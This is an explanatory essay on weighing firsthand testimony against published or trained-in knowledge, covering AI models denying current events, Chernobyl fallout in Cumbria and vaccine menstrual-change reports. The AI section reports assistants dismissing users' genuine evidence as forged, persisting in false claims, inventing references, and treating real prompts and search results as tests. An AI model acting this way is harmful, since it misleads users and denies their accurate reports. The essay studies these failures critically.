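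Karpathy told the story as a joke, and nobody was harmed, but it is an unusually clear case of an assistant rejecting a true report, because hardly anyone is wrong about the year. People lose track of the day of the month, but someone who had the wrong year would see the right one on every phone and receipt, and colleagues would correct them.

### Why the model had the wrong year

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. A model has no clock, so it can get the current date only from text somebody gives it. This text is usually the system prompt, the instructions the developer places before the user's first message. Karpathy suspected that his early version of Gemini 3 had an outdated system prompt.

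If nobody supplies the date, the model has to guess it, and its training data is misleading. Text written before the training cutoff can describe a later date only as a forecast, a plan or fiction. The training data may therefore have mentioned November 2025 many times, but never as the present.

Models also misjudge where their own knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tests a range of models with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 to find the date at which each model's answers suddenly get worse. For xAI's Grok-4, this was late 2024, which fits the November 2024 cutoff that xAI had declared. But when asked for its cutoff, Grok-4 gave November 2023. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021, about two years before its answers deteriorated. One likely reason is that people keep writing about any given month for years, so a model's training data contains relatively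 little about the last months before its cutoff.

Two outsiders, neither with evidence from inside Google, have suggested other causes. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, speculates that Google trained Gemini 3 on so many tests that it came to treat almost anything as a test. During a casual coding task, she asked it to estimate the chance that someone was evaluating it, and its answers ranged from 10% to 65%. A commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) wonders whether the cause is training against prompt injection, in which attackers plant text that takes control of a model, often by misleading it about its situation.

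Both ideas fit the reasoning that Gemini models write out before they answer, some of which users can read. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a post on a Google forum, describes a case from April 2025 in which the model attributed 2025 dates to a faulty clock on the user's machine. When asked what day it was, the model apologized, then described April 3, 2025 as "only about a year from now".

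In November 2025, Blair asked Gemini 3 to edit her factual newsletter. The system prompt gave the correct date, but the model's reasoning treated that date as imaginary, the newsletter as fiction, and OpenAI's GPT-5, which was already on the market, as unreal. None of this appeared in the editing suggestions she received.

*Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (jefftk, 2026), a blog post, reports the same thing in February 2026 with search switched on. When asked who led the Department of War, Gemini 3 found news stories from 2026 and wrote in its reasoning that they suggested "alternate reality or satire". For a question about the vice president, it concluded that the search results were almost certainly simulated. It treated the date in the prompt, February 12, 2026, as further evidence that somebody was testing it. Its final answers were nearly always reasonable, so anyone who read only those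 would have missed the problem. Users picked these examples because they were strange, so the examples can't show how common the problem is.

Google now advises developers to state the current date in the prompt. Its template for the Gemini 3 Flash model, which Tabbit reproduces, includes the line "Remember it is 2026 this year" and gives the cutoff as January 2025. Supplying both dates should help the model work out that it is missing at least a year of news. However, the February traces show that a correct date doesn't help if the model treats the prompt as part of a test. Another commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* suggested training models to expect surprises by telling them that search results will one day look as strange to them as the news would to someone who had spent months in a cave.

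### Assistants that denied the capture of Maduro

On January 3, 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York. Hours later, the magazine Wired asked several assistants why the United States had done this. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity, an AI search service, also denied it and added that any sensational claims probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". In *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, Marcus (2026) notes that Claude and Google's assistant did not make this mistake, and complains that Perplexity blamed the user for its own error.

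Wired called the wrong answers expected behavior, since the version of ChatGPT it used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disagrees. Two days after the raid, CJR's researchers put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the fault was probably in the step that decides whether to search. Searching takes time and computing power, so these products do it only for some questions, and the companies don't disclose how the products choose. Perplexity's spokesman told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so used less computing power to answer it, which would have made the answer worse.

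ChatGPT could still deny the capture three months later. In That Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* reproduces a conversation from April 2026 in which the blogger kept producing better evidence:

- He listed reputable outlets that had covered the capture, among them CNN, NPR and Al Jazeera. ChatGPT suggested that a search tool had invented the list or that the pages were spoofs.
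- He pasted in a BBC report. ChatGPT called it fabricated or corrupted, citing missing spaces in the byline and a stray "ADVERTISEMENT", both of which copying from a web page often produces.
- He pasted in a story from the Associated Press. ChatGPT granted that it looked more authentic, and said that this made the flaws more revealing.
- He quoted President Trump describing the raid in his State of the Union address. ChatGPT called the passage a pastiche of Trump's style. He then posted the whole speech, and it replied that the story was "too clean".

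ChatGPT finally changed its answer because of a side story about an American soldier accused of using inside knowledge to bet on the raid. It accepted that several outlets were reporting a real case, and soon conceded that Maduro appeared to be in American custody. It said it was relying on "the material in this conversation", which included the articles it had just dismissed as fakes.

The same month, ChatGPT told the writer Abe Gurko that Eric Adams was still mayor of New York, although Zohran Mamdani had taken office on January 1. Gurko writes in *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out* (2026) that ChatGPT eventually conceded. But when he showed it his essay about the argument, it again told him that Adams was mayor and said he couldn't publish the piece as written. A reader who asked ChatGPT the same question got the same wrong answer, and ChatGPT corrected itself after the reader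 told it to search.

These two men had learned of the events from the news, so their claims weren't firsthand. Their advantage was that the assistant could read this year's news only by searching.

Models can learn to admit that they don't know. Pęzik and colleagues instructed each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. On events after the last sharp drop in each model's knowledge, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 95% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 99%, but GPT-OSS-120B only 32%. But those were neutral questions, and a model that declines to guess who won an election might still contradict a user who names the winner. Gemini 3 Pro seems especially unlikely to decline. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* cites a test of factual knowledge in which the model gave a wrong answer 88% of the time when it didn't have the right one, compared with 26% for Claude 4.5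 Haiku.

### How the evidence came to count for nothing

ChatGPT's main argument against the capture was that such an event would have left an enormous trail of reports. It would have, but ChatGPT's training data would contain no reports of a raid in January 2026 whether or not the raid took place. Their absence was therefore not evidence against the raid, just as the absence of a side effect from a trial's records is not evidence against it if no staff asked about it. An outdated published consensus has the same problem. However many sources agreed that Maduro was president, none could have recorded his capture if they were all published before it.

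Gemini 3 made this mistake about the date. Its training data ended around the start of 2025 and would end there whatever year it was used in, so it couldn't infer from the lack of later news how much time had passed. It did have one good clue in how models are released and used. Companies test a model for months before releasing it, and people then use it for months or years, so when a member of the public talks to a model, the date is almost always well past its cutoff.

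Some invented numbers illustrate how much Karpathy's word alone should have changed Gemini 3's estimate of the year. Suppose the probability that a user says it is 2025 is 0.9 if it is 2025, and 0.01 if it is 2024, when the user would be joking or running a test. The likelihood ratio is then 90. A model that sensibly starts with odds of 19:1 in favor of 2025 should end at 1,710:1. Even a model that starts with a 1% probability of 2025 should reach about 48%.

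The articles and pictures that come next aren't independent of his word, because a joker might forge them too, just as nine sailors might all repeat one ambassador's story. But forging news stories, encyclopedia entries and image results is a lot of work for a joke. If half of honest users would produce such a collection, and only one joker in fifty would, the collection is 25 times as likely to come from a given honest user as from a given joker. The model began at 1% and is now at about 96%.

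Gemini 3 instead gave the documents almost no weight. It had concluded that the year was 2024, so it inferred that documents from 2025 must be fake. It used the improbability of the date to doubt Karpathy, then used it again to doubt each thing he showed it. The "dead giveaways" added little evidence of fakery, because anyone looking for something odd in a thumbnail will usually find it, whether or not the picture is real.

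ChatGPT's treatment of the news stories also breaks a rule of probability. The probability of a claim before looking for evidence must equal the average of its probability if the evidence turns up and its probability if it doesn't, weighted by the chance of each. Suppose ChatGPT gave the capture a probability of 10% and thought there was a 50% chance that an authentic-looking news story would appear. If such a story would lower the probability to 5%, its absence would have to raise it to 15%. ChatGPT took the lack of reports as a reason to disbelieve, asked to see an article, and then took the article's authentic look as another reason, so no evidence the blogger could have pasted in would have helped him.

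Search helped Karpathy convince Gemini 3 that it was 2025, partly because the model fetched the pages itself and a user can't easily forge those. That would have been a fair reason to trust the pages more than his attachments. But by February, models in the same family were calling their own search results simulated, which left them with no source that could have corrected them.

### The case for caution

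Users do invent events to test or embarrass an assistant, and an assistant that repeats a false report about a head of state can spread it. People also fake images of real events. Eurovision News Spotlight's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) and PolitiFact (2026) both dealt with fabricated images of the raid. An assistant that doubted a photograph of the raid could easily have been right that it was fake, but it would have been wrong to conclude that there had been no raid.

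Real news can look very much like a test. Two websites that summarized Wired's article made the same mistake as ChatGPT. The AI Report's *AI Chatbots Show Mixed Accuracy on Breaking News Events* called the capture a "fabricated scenario", and *AI Chatbots and Real-Time News* (2026) called it a "fictional event". Pages like these may also end up in later models' training data.

Resistance to false premises is often useful. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns developers that if a prompt contradicts real-world facts, for example by stating that crabs are fictional, Gemini 3 may fall back on its training data. Most users would want that for crabs, which are still as real as they were before the training cutoff, but prime ministers change. In That Howling Infinite's *Diligent chatbot unearths fool's gold* describes asking ChatGPT about a meme claiming that Japan would bar Israeli visitors.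 ChatGPT called the meme almost certainly false, partly because it named Sanae Takaichi as prime minister, which she was. Even if the verdict was correct, ChatGPT had treated a true statement as evidence of forgery.

ChatGPT was also right that a more surprising claim needs better evidence. Before January 2026, few people would have expected the United States to seize a sitting president, so an assistant that hears of it in one unsupported sentence has reason to hesitate. A hesitant answer would have been that the event might have happened after the model's training ended and that it needed to check. ChatGPT instead denied the event, which was a confident claim about a period the model had no record of.

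Karpathy's claim wasn't surprising, and accepting it would have risked little. If he had been joking, Gemini 3 would have got some dates wrong in a conversation with someone who knew the right ones. Rejecting a true date can do more damage. In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user of Google's coding tool describes accepting the model's offer to add references to a website. Every link was invented, and the model's explanation was that it had treated 2026 as the future. Google's ordinary Gemini app gave the same user several current, working sources.

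By May 22, Mamdani had been mayor of New York for almost five months. That day, the blogger who had argued about Maduro asked ChatGPT whether it had changed its mind about the city's mayor. It replied that it should have said, "I may be relying on outdated information." A message later, it added that it had overcorrected by implying that it had evidence for Mamdani when it had none, and it apparently still hadn't looked him up.

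## Cumbrian sheep farmers and the scientists after Chernobyl

Published findings can mislead because they are too old, as when ChatGPT denied the capture of Maduro, or because somebody applies them in the wrong place. In early May 1986, thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists used research on a different kind of soil to forecast how long the caesium would stay in the sheep. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), by the sociologist Brian Wynne, tells the story using more than 50 interviews with farmers, officials, scientists and others. The case became a standard example of people without scientific training knowing things the experts needed.

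### From three weeks to 26 years

At first the government said there was no risk to health. Officials then found lamb from the Cumbrian fells (the open hills) with 1,500 becquerels of radioactive caesium per kilogram, above the limit of 1,000. *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, by the radiation-protection specialist Nisbet (2026), dates this finding to May 13. On June 20, the agriculture minister, Michael Jopling, banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for 21 days. He said that levels would fall before the lambs went to market, according to Hansard (1986), the record of parliamentary debates. On July 3 he announced the release of over 1,200 holdings and another three weeks of restrictions for the rest, according to a written answer in Hansard (1986). On July 24 the ban became indefinite.

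The controls originally covered about 9,800 holdings and more than 4 million sheep across the United Kingdom, according to *The Removal of Post-Chernobyl Sheep Controls* (Wearne, 2012), a paper for the board of the Food Standards Agency. Nisbet counts 1,670 of those farms in England. Wynne's figure of about 500 for Cumbria is much lower, perhaps because he left out the farms that Jopling released in July. By March 2012, 327 farms in North Wales and 8 in Cumbria were still restricted. The agency lifted the last controls on June 1 of that year.

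The 26 years of restrictions somewhat exaggerate the scientists' error. *An Assessment of Radiocaesium Activity Concentrations in Sheep in Restricted Areas* (Field, 2011) notes that no Cumbrian sheep had failed the test for several years. The last farms remained restricted partly because the rules required a whole flock to pass in two consecutive years, and testing every flock took a lot of staff. But about 150 Cumbrian farms were still restricted when Wynne published his paper, six years after officials had told farmers to expect restrictions for three weeks.

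### How a sound finding produced a wrong forecast

The forecast started from the fact that lambs excrete caesium quickly. According to Nisbet, the concentration halves in about 12 days. If a lamb with 1,500 becquerels per kilogram stops eating contaminated grass, it should therefore be down to about 450 after three weeks, well below the limit.

The scientists expected the new grass to be clean. They thought rain would wash the caesium into the soil, where clay would bind it and keep roots from taking it up. They therefore expected each lamb to get one dose of caesium and gradually lose it.

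Caesium does become fixed in the lowland clay soils where researchers had studied it, but the fells have acid, peaty soil. Cheshire and a fellow soil scientist explain that caesium in organic soils is not fixed, but doesn't quickly wash away either. It therefore stayed near the surface among the roots, got into the new grass and contaminated the lambs again.

*A comparison of caesium 137 and 134 activity in sheep* (Howard, Beresford and colleagues, 2000) compared lambs that stayed on the fells with lambs moved to lowland pasture. The lambs on lowland pasture lost half their caesium in about ten days, while those on the fells lost very little. So the scientists were right about how fast lambs excrete caesium but wrong about the grass on the fells. Some lowland farmers made a good profit by buying contaminated hill sheep cheaply, waiting for the caesium to fall and then selling them.

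The clay research was correct, but it was wrongly applied to upland peat. Scientists had studied that peat too, but according to Wynne they had looked at physical processes such as erosion and how deep material sank, not at whether caesium stayed chemically mobile. Some ecologists later told his team that they had known about the problem and had warned the government. If so, the official view left out something that some scientists knew, though the ecologists may have misremembered, as people often do when they recall having been right.

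Wynne's 1992 paper does not report that the farmers predicted years of contamination. One farmer told the interviewers that his theory was "we don't know", and that the scientists should have kept quiet and waited. A Welsh farmer whom Nisbet quotes had presumed that it would all be over within weeks or months. The lack of a prediction is unsurprising, since nobody can see caesium moving through peat. Yet in some retellings the farmers foresaw what happened. Waldman, in *The Physicist and the Shepherd*, writes that they predicted years of contamination while the physicists predicted three weeks.

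### What the farmers did know

The farmers knew about grass, sheep and the fells. When caesium levels stayed high, officials advised them to keep their lambs longer on the cleaner grass in the valleys. *Chernobyl radiocaesium in an upland sheep farm ecosystem* (Howard and Beresford, 1989) confirmed that caesium in upland sheep fell when they were moved down to a farm's enclosed land. But hill farms have very little valley grass, and one farmer said a full flock would reduce it to a desert in days. It would also leave too little for the ewes that were to bear the next year's lambs. Farmers normally sell lambs a few at a time, which leaves more grass for the rest. The officials were right about caesium but needed the farmers to tell them that their advice was unworkable on a hill farm.

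Officials made other mistakes of this kind. One expected contamination levels to fall once the sheep were eating imported feed such as straw, but a farmer said he had never heard of a sheep that would even look at straw as fodder. Officials also underestimated how hard it is to gather sheep from open fells for testing, and treated farms as alike although conditions differed even within one small valley. Farmers who took the advice to wait sometimes lost their compensation as well, because they had not sold within the set period.

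The farmers also saw inspectors test live sheep by holding a radiation counter against each animal's rump, which was difficult because sheep jump about. One farmer described a session in which 13 or 14 sheep failed the first test and all but three of those passed a second. Even without knowing which reading was right, he could report that the readings varied more than the official statements suggested.

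### The bentonite trial

In the most famous episode, scientists tested bentonite, a clay mineral that binds caesium. They spread it on plots of fell at different rates, fenced sheep in on the plots and compared their caesium levels with those of sheep on untreated ground. The farmers warned that the sheep were used to roaming open land and would "waste", or lose condition, if penned, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning. Wynne writes that they later quietly abandoned the experiments for the reasons the farmers had given.

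The published results support the farmers' prediction better than their explanation. *The effect of treating pastures with bentonite on the transfer of 137Cs* (Beresford, Lamb and colleagues, 1989) reports that ewes on the repeatedly treated pasture lost 18% of their body weight and ate 39% less grass. The researchers suggested that the bentonite itself might be responsible. Wynne objects that they ignored the possible effect of the fences. But if fencing was the main cause, ewes penned on untreated ground should have lost as much weight, and the researchers link the loss to the repeated treatment. In January 1988, a minister told Parliament that bentonite could reduce caesium in animals but that there was not yet a practicable way to use it generally (Hansard, 1988).

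The scientists should still have considered what the farmers said. The farmers had handled these animals for years, and their warning was specific. The scientists could easily have checked it before the trial by weighing some penned sheep and some free ones on untreated land. This would also have shown whether the farmers' explanation was right.

### Sellafield

The area that stayed contaminated formed a crescent near Sellafield, a large nuclear plant on the Cumbrian coast. In 1957, when the plant was called Windscale, a reactor there had caught fire and spread caesium over much the same hills. Farmers had to pour away milk for weeks, and the authorities kept much about the fire secret for decades. Many farmers now suspected that the caesium in their sheep came from Sellafield rather than Chernobyl. One had noticed that steam from the plant's cooling towers met the fells just where the radiation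 was highest.

Officials answered that the caesium had a "fingerprint", the ratio of caesium-137 to the much faster-decaying caesium-134. Chaplow, in *Post-Chernobyl UK radiocaesium surveys*, puts this ratio at about 2:1 in fresh Chernobyl fallout. Older material has lost most of its caesium-134, and Wynne gives a typical ratio for Sellafield of about 10:1. Jopling told Parliament on June 20 that the ratio in the lambs was characteristic of Chernobyl and not of anything to do with Sellafield.

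The fingerprint can also show how much of a mixture is old. Suppose half the caesium-137 in a patch of soil came from Chernobyl and the other half is so old that its caesium-134 has disappeared. For every 100 units of caesium-137 there would be 25 of caesium-134, a ratio of 4:1. Scientists who later made this kind of calculation found a good deal of old caesium:

| Study | Cumbrian sites | Share of caesium-137 from before Chernobyl |
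|---|---|---|
| Horrill and Howard | Corney Fell, Ennerdale, Wastwater | 17%, 38%, 34% |
| Beresford and colleagues | two sites in the restricted area | 59%, 44% |

The first row is from Horrill and Howard (1991), *Chernobyl fallout in three areas of upland pasture in West Cumbria*, and the second is from Beresford, Howard and colleagues (1992), *The uptake by vegetation of Chernobyl and aged radiocaesium*.

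The farmer who told Wynne's team "I still think it was here before" was therefore partly right. But those who said that none of the caesium came from Chernobyl were wrong, because Chernobyl supplied between 41% and 83% of it at these five sites. The figures don't show how much of the older caesium came from Windscale, since some of it was fallout from nuclear weapons tests. Contamination from Sellafield also can't be the reason that about three times as many farms were restricted in Wales as in England.

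Jopling may even have been right about the lambs. Beresford and colleagues found that more of the old caesium had sunk deep into the soil, where plants took up less of it. Lambs that had just eaten grass with fresh fallout on it could therefore have had a Chernobyl ratio while the soil held plenty of older caesium. But his statement didn't establish the ministry's claim that there had been no significant contamination before the accident.

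The farmers asked the ministry for its pre-Chernobyl measurements from the fell tops. It sent them a document with only post-Chernobyl data, and then figures from the coastal lowlands. Nisbet confirms that nobody had measured the nearby uplands. The ministry had no good basis for its claim, and the farmers found this out by asking for the right evidence. Some of them also concluded that the authorities had secretly measured high levels and were waiting for an accident to blame. Wynne found the history of earlier research too tangled to settle, but neglect explains the missing data at least as easily.

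Farmers had good reason to trust official assurances less after two failed forecasts. However, the isotope ratio measurement didn't depend on how caesium behaves in clay, so the failed forecasts were only weak evidence against it. The farmers' suspicion was weak evidence too, because after the secrecy over the 1957 fire, many of them would probably have suspected Sellafield even if it had released nothing. Their reports about valley grass were much stronger evidence, because they had seen what a flock does to a field and had little reason to make it up.

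### Local knowledge or uncertified expertise?

To explain why the farmers stopped believing the scientists, Wynne argues that people judge scientific advice by how the institutions behind it have behaved, and that this is reasonable. The farmers asked whether predictions came true, whether scientists used other people's knowledge and admitted mistakes, and whom they worked for. Some of these questions resemble Goldman's tests for choosing between experts. Wynne blames the scientists' habit of sounding certain and treating all farms alike, and says they overlooked the farmers' knowledge because nobody had written it down. He wanted scientific bodies to accept criticism not only from other specialists but from a wider group of people.

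Wynne finds that underneath these judgments, people were defending their identity and their ties to one another. For example, farmers rarely voiced their suspicions of Sellafield in public, because relatives and neighbours worked there. Their silence shows that a witness who says nothing may still disagree. But loyalty and resentment can support both true and false beliefs, so this part of his explanation doesn't help a hearer decide which of the farmers' claims to accept.

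In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) draw a narrower lesson. They reject the phrase "lay expertise" as a contradiction in terms and argue that the farmers were experts without certificates, a small group with knowledge as specialised as any scientist's. On their reading, the case shows two groups of specialists failing to combine what they knew, and gives no reason to think that the public in general has scientific expertise.

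Collins and Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. People with *contributory* expertise know enough to add to a field, and people with *interactional* expertise know enough to discuss it well with those who work in it. The farmers could contribute but couldn't speak the scientists' language. Collins and Evans say that only one side needs to learn the other's language, and that the scientists should have done so. Failing that, someone who understood both sides could have translated for the farmers.

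Expertise also differs from having a stake in the outcome. Collins and Evans imagine London financiers buying the farms just before Chernobyl and keeping the farmers on as managers. The financiers would gain the owners' rights, but the farmers would still have all the knowledge. Wearne reports that some farmers, mostly Welsh, opposed ending the controls. They accepted that the meat was safe, but feared that shoppers might not. They had a right to a say because their livelihoods were at risk, but their objection was not evidence that the lamb was dangerous.

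Collins and Evans illustrate the opposite mistake with a public test in 1984, when a British electricity board crashed a train into a flask of the kind that carried spent nuclear fuel. The flask survived, and the board's chairman presented this as proof of safety. Spectators saw the crash but didn't have the knowledge to judge what it proved. They couldn't know that the missing rails beyond the point of impact, and the missing wheels on the flask's wagon, might have made the crash less severe.

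In *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter "science"?* (2008), Wynne complained that Collins and Evans, among others, had misunderstood his work. His 1992 paper is indeed more about trust and identity than about who qualifies as an expert. Collins and Evans's distinction is more useful for deciding whom to believe about what, but they apply it too generously. They credit the farmers with long experience of sheep on mildly radioactive grassland. The farmers had lived beside such grassland for decades, but without instruments they couldn't have learned how caesium behaved in it. Their expertise was in how sheep graze and what happens to penned animals.

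### Does the finding cover this place?

When someone with firsthand knowledge of a place contradicts a published finding, the listener should work out what the finding depends on, to see whether it applies to the conditions there. The three-week forecast depended on lambs excreting caesium quickly, clay binding what reached the soil, and farms having enough clean grass. Physiologists could vouch for the first, and soil chemists could have said that peat doesn't bind caesium as clay does. The farmers could have told both groups that the sheep spent most of their time on peat and that the valley grass would run out.

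Almost anyone can say that their case is different, so the difference should count only if it affects something the finding relies on. The soil matters here because the forecast assumed clay soil. If a farmer had said that his family had kept sheep on the same fell for two centuries, that would have been a reason to ask him about the fell, but not to expect caesium to behave differently there.

Someone can show that a finding doesn't apply without having a better one. If a farmer had pointed out in June 1986 that his sheep grazed on peat, the scientists would have had good reason to withdraw the three-week forecast, but no reason to replace it with three years or thirty. They would still have had to go up the fell and measure the new grass.

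## Two sets of side-effect reports: menstrual changes after COVID-19 vaccines and muscle pain on statins

In early 2021, people who had just had a COVID-19 vaccine began saying online that their next period had come late or was unusually heavy. Doctors had no finding to apply to these reports, unlike the scientists in Cumbria, who had applied a sound finding to the wrong soil. The manufacturers couldn't say whether the vaccine was responsible, because trial participants had not been asked about their periods.

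People taking statins, which lower cholesterol to help prevent heart attacks and strokes, have been reporting muscle pain for much longer. In patient registries and everyday practice, up to a third of them have muscle symptoms, according to *Statin intolerance and statin-associated muscular pain*. Both groups were large, and there is no reason to doubt that nearly everyone in them was sincere. Researchers who tested the reports found that the vaccines probably do delay periods slightly, but that statins cause only a small part of the pain people blame on them.

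### What the vaccine trials didn't ask

In *Investigating trends in those who experience menstrual bleeding changes after SARS-CoV-2 vaccination*, Lee, Junkins and colleagues (2022) explain that nobody knew whether the vaccines affected periods because vaccine trials usually watch closely for side effects for only about a week, and the later follow-up doesn't include questions about periods. Doctors and public health experts nevertheless told the media that there was "no data" or "no biological mechanism" to support a link, while others blamed stress.

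"No data" accurately described the trials. But nobody had asked about periods, so the lack of data was hardly evidence against the reports. Patients can easily hear a doctor's "no data" as "no effect", and a woman whose period has just come ten days late may also hear it as "I don't believe you". If prejudice motivated some of these answers, they were cases of what Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice.

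The claim about mechanisms was harder to defend. Lee and colleagues point out that vaccines affect inflammation and blood clotting, and that the uterus relies on both processes to repair itself and end a period. They also cite a 1913 study that linked typhoid vaccine to menstrual irregularities in more than half of the women studied.

A consensus can fail in this way even if nobody has published a mistake. The experts agreed, but they had all read the same literature, which contained almost no studies on the question, so their agreement was weak evidence that they were right.

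The gap can do harm even if the reports are wrong. Boniface, Darney and colleagues (2025), in *Menstrual Cycle Length Changes Following Vaccination Against Influenza Alone or With COVID-19*, describe a case in Japan, where girls and young women reported menstrual disturbances and other problems after receiving the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer. The government suspended its programme in 2013, and uptake fell from 70% to less than 1%, which researchers estimate will lead to about 10,000 preventable deaths over 50 years. Later investigations did not establish a link between the vaccine and menstrual disturbances, according to Ljung, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Association between SARS-CoV-2 vaccination and healthcare contacts for menstrual disturbance and bleeding*. But nobody had data to answer the reports when they first spread.

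### Asking 39,000 people

Lee and colleagues put a survey online on April 7, 2021, and announced it on Twitter. More than 92,000 people submitted responses in under three months. The team analysed the answers of 39,129 respondents who were fully vaccinated and, to their knowledge, had never had COVID-19. Among those with regular cycles, 42% said they had bled more heavily than usual after a dose, and 44% reported no change. Of 238 respondents who were past menopause and not taking hormones, 66% reported bleeding.

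These figures can't be read as rates. Many people found the survey by searching the web for an explanation of their own symptoms, and someone well past menopause has little reason to fill in a questionnaire about periods unless they have had unexpected bleeding. This kind of bias can greatly inflate the percentages. If 7% of people bled more heavily, and they were ten times as likely as everyone else to take part, they would make up 43% of the respondents.

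The survey also had no unvaccinated group, and periods vary even without vaccination. The review *COVID-19 and abnormal uterine bleeding* describes a study of people who tracked their cycles with an app, in which about 34.5% of unvaccinated users recorded more bleeding. Lee and colleagues said their survey could not show how common the changes were or whether vaccines caused them.

It was still worth doing because it showed researchers where to look. For example, more than half of those who noticed a change after their first dose noticed it over a week later, when close monitoring in a typical trial would have ended. Nobody had studied bleeding after menopause in this context before. Official reporting systems are useful in the same limited way. Lareb's *Heavy menstrual bleeding in product information Pfizer and Moderna vaccines* counts 9,379 Dutch reports of menstrual bleeding by the end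 of October 2022, and the Swedish authorities had received about 8,000 reports of menstrual disturbances by November. Neither number means much unless we know how many people would have had the same trouble without a vaccine.

### What the apps recorded

Alison Edelman, a gynaecologist in Oregon, found a better source in Natural Cycles, a birth control app whose users log their periods as they happen, so the data don't depend on people searching their memories for something odd after reading about it in the news. In *Association Between Menstrual Cycle Length and Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Vaccination* (2022), Edelman, Boniface and colleagues studied American users with normal cycles. They compared the length of the cycle in which each user had a dose with her average over the three cycles before, then compared that change with the change in unvaccinated users over a similar period.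 They later extended the work to users around the world in *Association between menstrual cycle length and covid-19 vaccination* (2022).

The worldwide study includes the American data, so the two don't count as separate witnesses. *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women's Health Study* does, because it used a different group of people. All three found that cycles became longer by less than a day on average:

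| Study | People | Extra days, first dose | Extra days, second dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edelman and colleagues, United States | 3,959 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Edelman and colleagues, worldwide | 19,622 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Apple Women's Health Study (Pfizer and Moderna) | 9,652 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

In the worldwide study, the 743 users who had both doses within one cycle had a larger delay of 3.7 days. Cycles went back to normal immediately after the vaccine cycle, except in this group, where they were still slightly long. Doctors don't usually worry about a change of less than eight days, but a person waiting for her period may worry about a much shorter delay.

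Anxiety about the vaccine could explain the delay, and these studies can't rule it out because none of them gave anyone a dummy injection. According to CIDRAP's *COVID vaccination in first half of menstrual cycle*, the delay of about a day appeared only in people who had their dose before ovulation. This makes it unlikely that users were simply logging their periods differently because of the news, since that should have produced a delay whether the dose came before or after ovulation. Stress is harder to exclude, because it might also act mainly before ovulation. But Boniface and colleagues later found a similar delay, of 0.40 days, after an ordinary flu vaccine, which caused much less alarm. That delay was no longer statistically significant, however, once they excluded people with gynaecological or thyroid disorders.

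The vaccines probably do delay periods, but an individual could easily be wrong about whether one delayed hers. In the worldwide study, 6.2% of vaccinated users had a change of eight days or more in the cycle of their first dose, compared with 5.0% of unvaccinated users in the matching cycle. If the vaccinated users would otherwise have been like the unvaccinated ones, about four in five of these large changes would have happened anyway. For users who had both doses in one cycle, the figure was 13.5%, and by the same reasoning the vaccine caused more than 60% of their large changes. When somebody says that the vaccine made her period nine days late, the chance that she is right depends a good deal on whether she had both doses in one cycle.

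### Heavier bleeding and the Swedish registers

The evidence for heavier bleeding, the most common change in Lee's survey, is weaker. Edelman and colleagues found no meaningful change in how long periods lasted, and the app study in the review found no difference in the number of heavy days.

Ljung and colleagues linked Swedish vaccination records to the medical records of 2.9 million women and girls, and looked for visits to a doctor or hospital about menstrual problems or unexpected bleeding. Between 8 and 90 days after a dose, visits for menstrual disturbance were 38% more frequent than among the unvaccinated. After the researchers adjusted for age, previous illness and how often each person normally saw a doctor, the difference fell to 6%.

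Bleeding after menopause was 25% more frequent in the weeks after a third dose, but it was 28% more frequent in the first seven days. Ljung and colleagues had chosen that week as a control period because hardly anyone could notice a problem, get an appointment and receive a diagnosis that quickly. An increase in that week suggests a cause other than the vaccine, such as people getting vaccinated shortly before an appointment they had already booked. They concluded that their results gave no substantial support for a causal link.

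This study looked for menstrual changes and found little, so it deserves more weight than the lack of reports in the original trials. But it only covered changes that led to a medical visit, and few people see a doctor because a period is a day late or somewhat heavy. So although the study is good evidence that the vaccines didn't cause serious menstrual problems on a large scale, we can't learn much from it about the milder changes that most people were describing.

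In June 2022, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee found no link between the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines and absent periods, according to Belgium's medicines agency, AFMPS (2022). But in October, the committee recommended adding heavy menstrual bleeding to the product information for both vaccines as a side effect of unknown frequency. The European agency's *Meeting highlights from the Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee (PRAC) 24–27 October* (2022) says there was "at least a reasonable possibility" that the vaccines caused it. Most cases appeared to be temporary and not serious.

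A reasonable possibility is a lower standard than proof, and the committee was probably right to use it. Adding a line to a leaflet takes little effort, and people who know that a heavy period may follow the injection are less likely to be frightened if they have one. *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual bleeding disturbances among women of fertile age*, a Norwegian study, reports that most of the available research had a moderate to high risk of bias. That is a good reason to say that the frequency is unknown, as the committee did.

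### A late period is not infertility

While some experts were dismissing the reports, opponents of the vaccines were treating them as a sign of lasting damage to fertility. Somebody who tracks her cycle can observe that her period came six days late, but she can't tell from this whether she will be able to have a child in three years.

The agency found no evidence that the menstrual changes affect fertility. Doctors had used nearly the same phrase about periods in 2021, but this time researchers had studied the question. Lee and colleagues cite several studies that found the vaccines safe for fertility and pregnancy, and the delay in Edelman's data was temporary. Short disturbances that leave fertility intact are also not unusual. Running a marathon, for example, can change a woman's hormone levels for a while without making her infertile.

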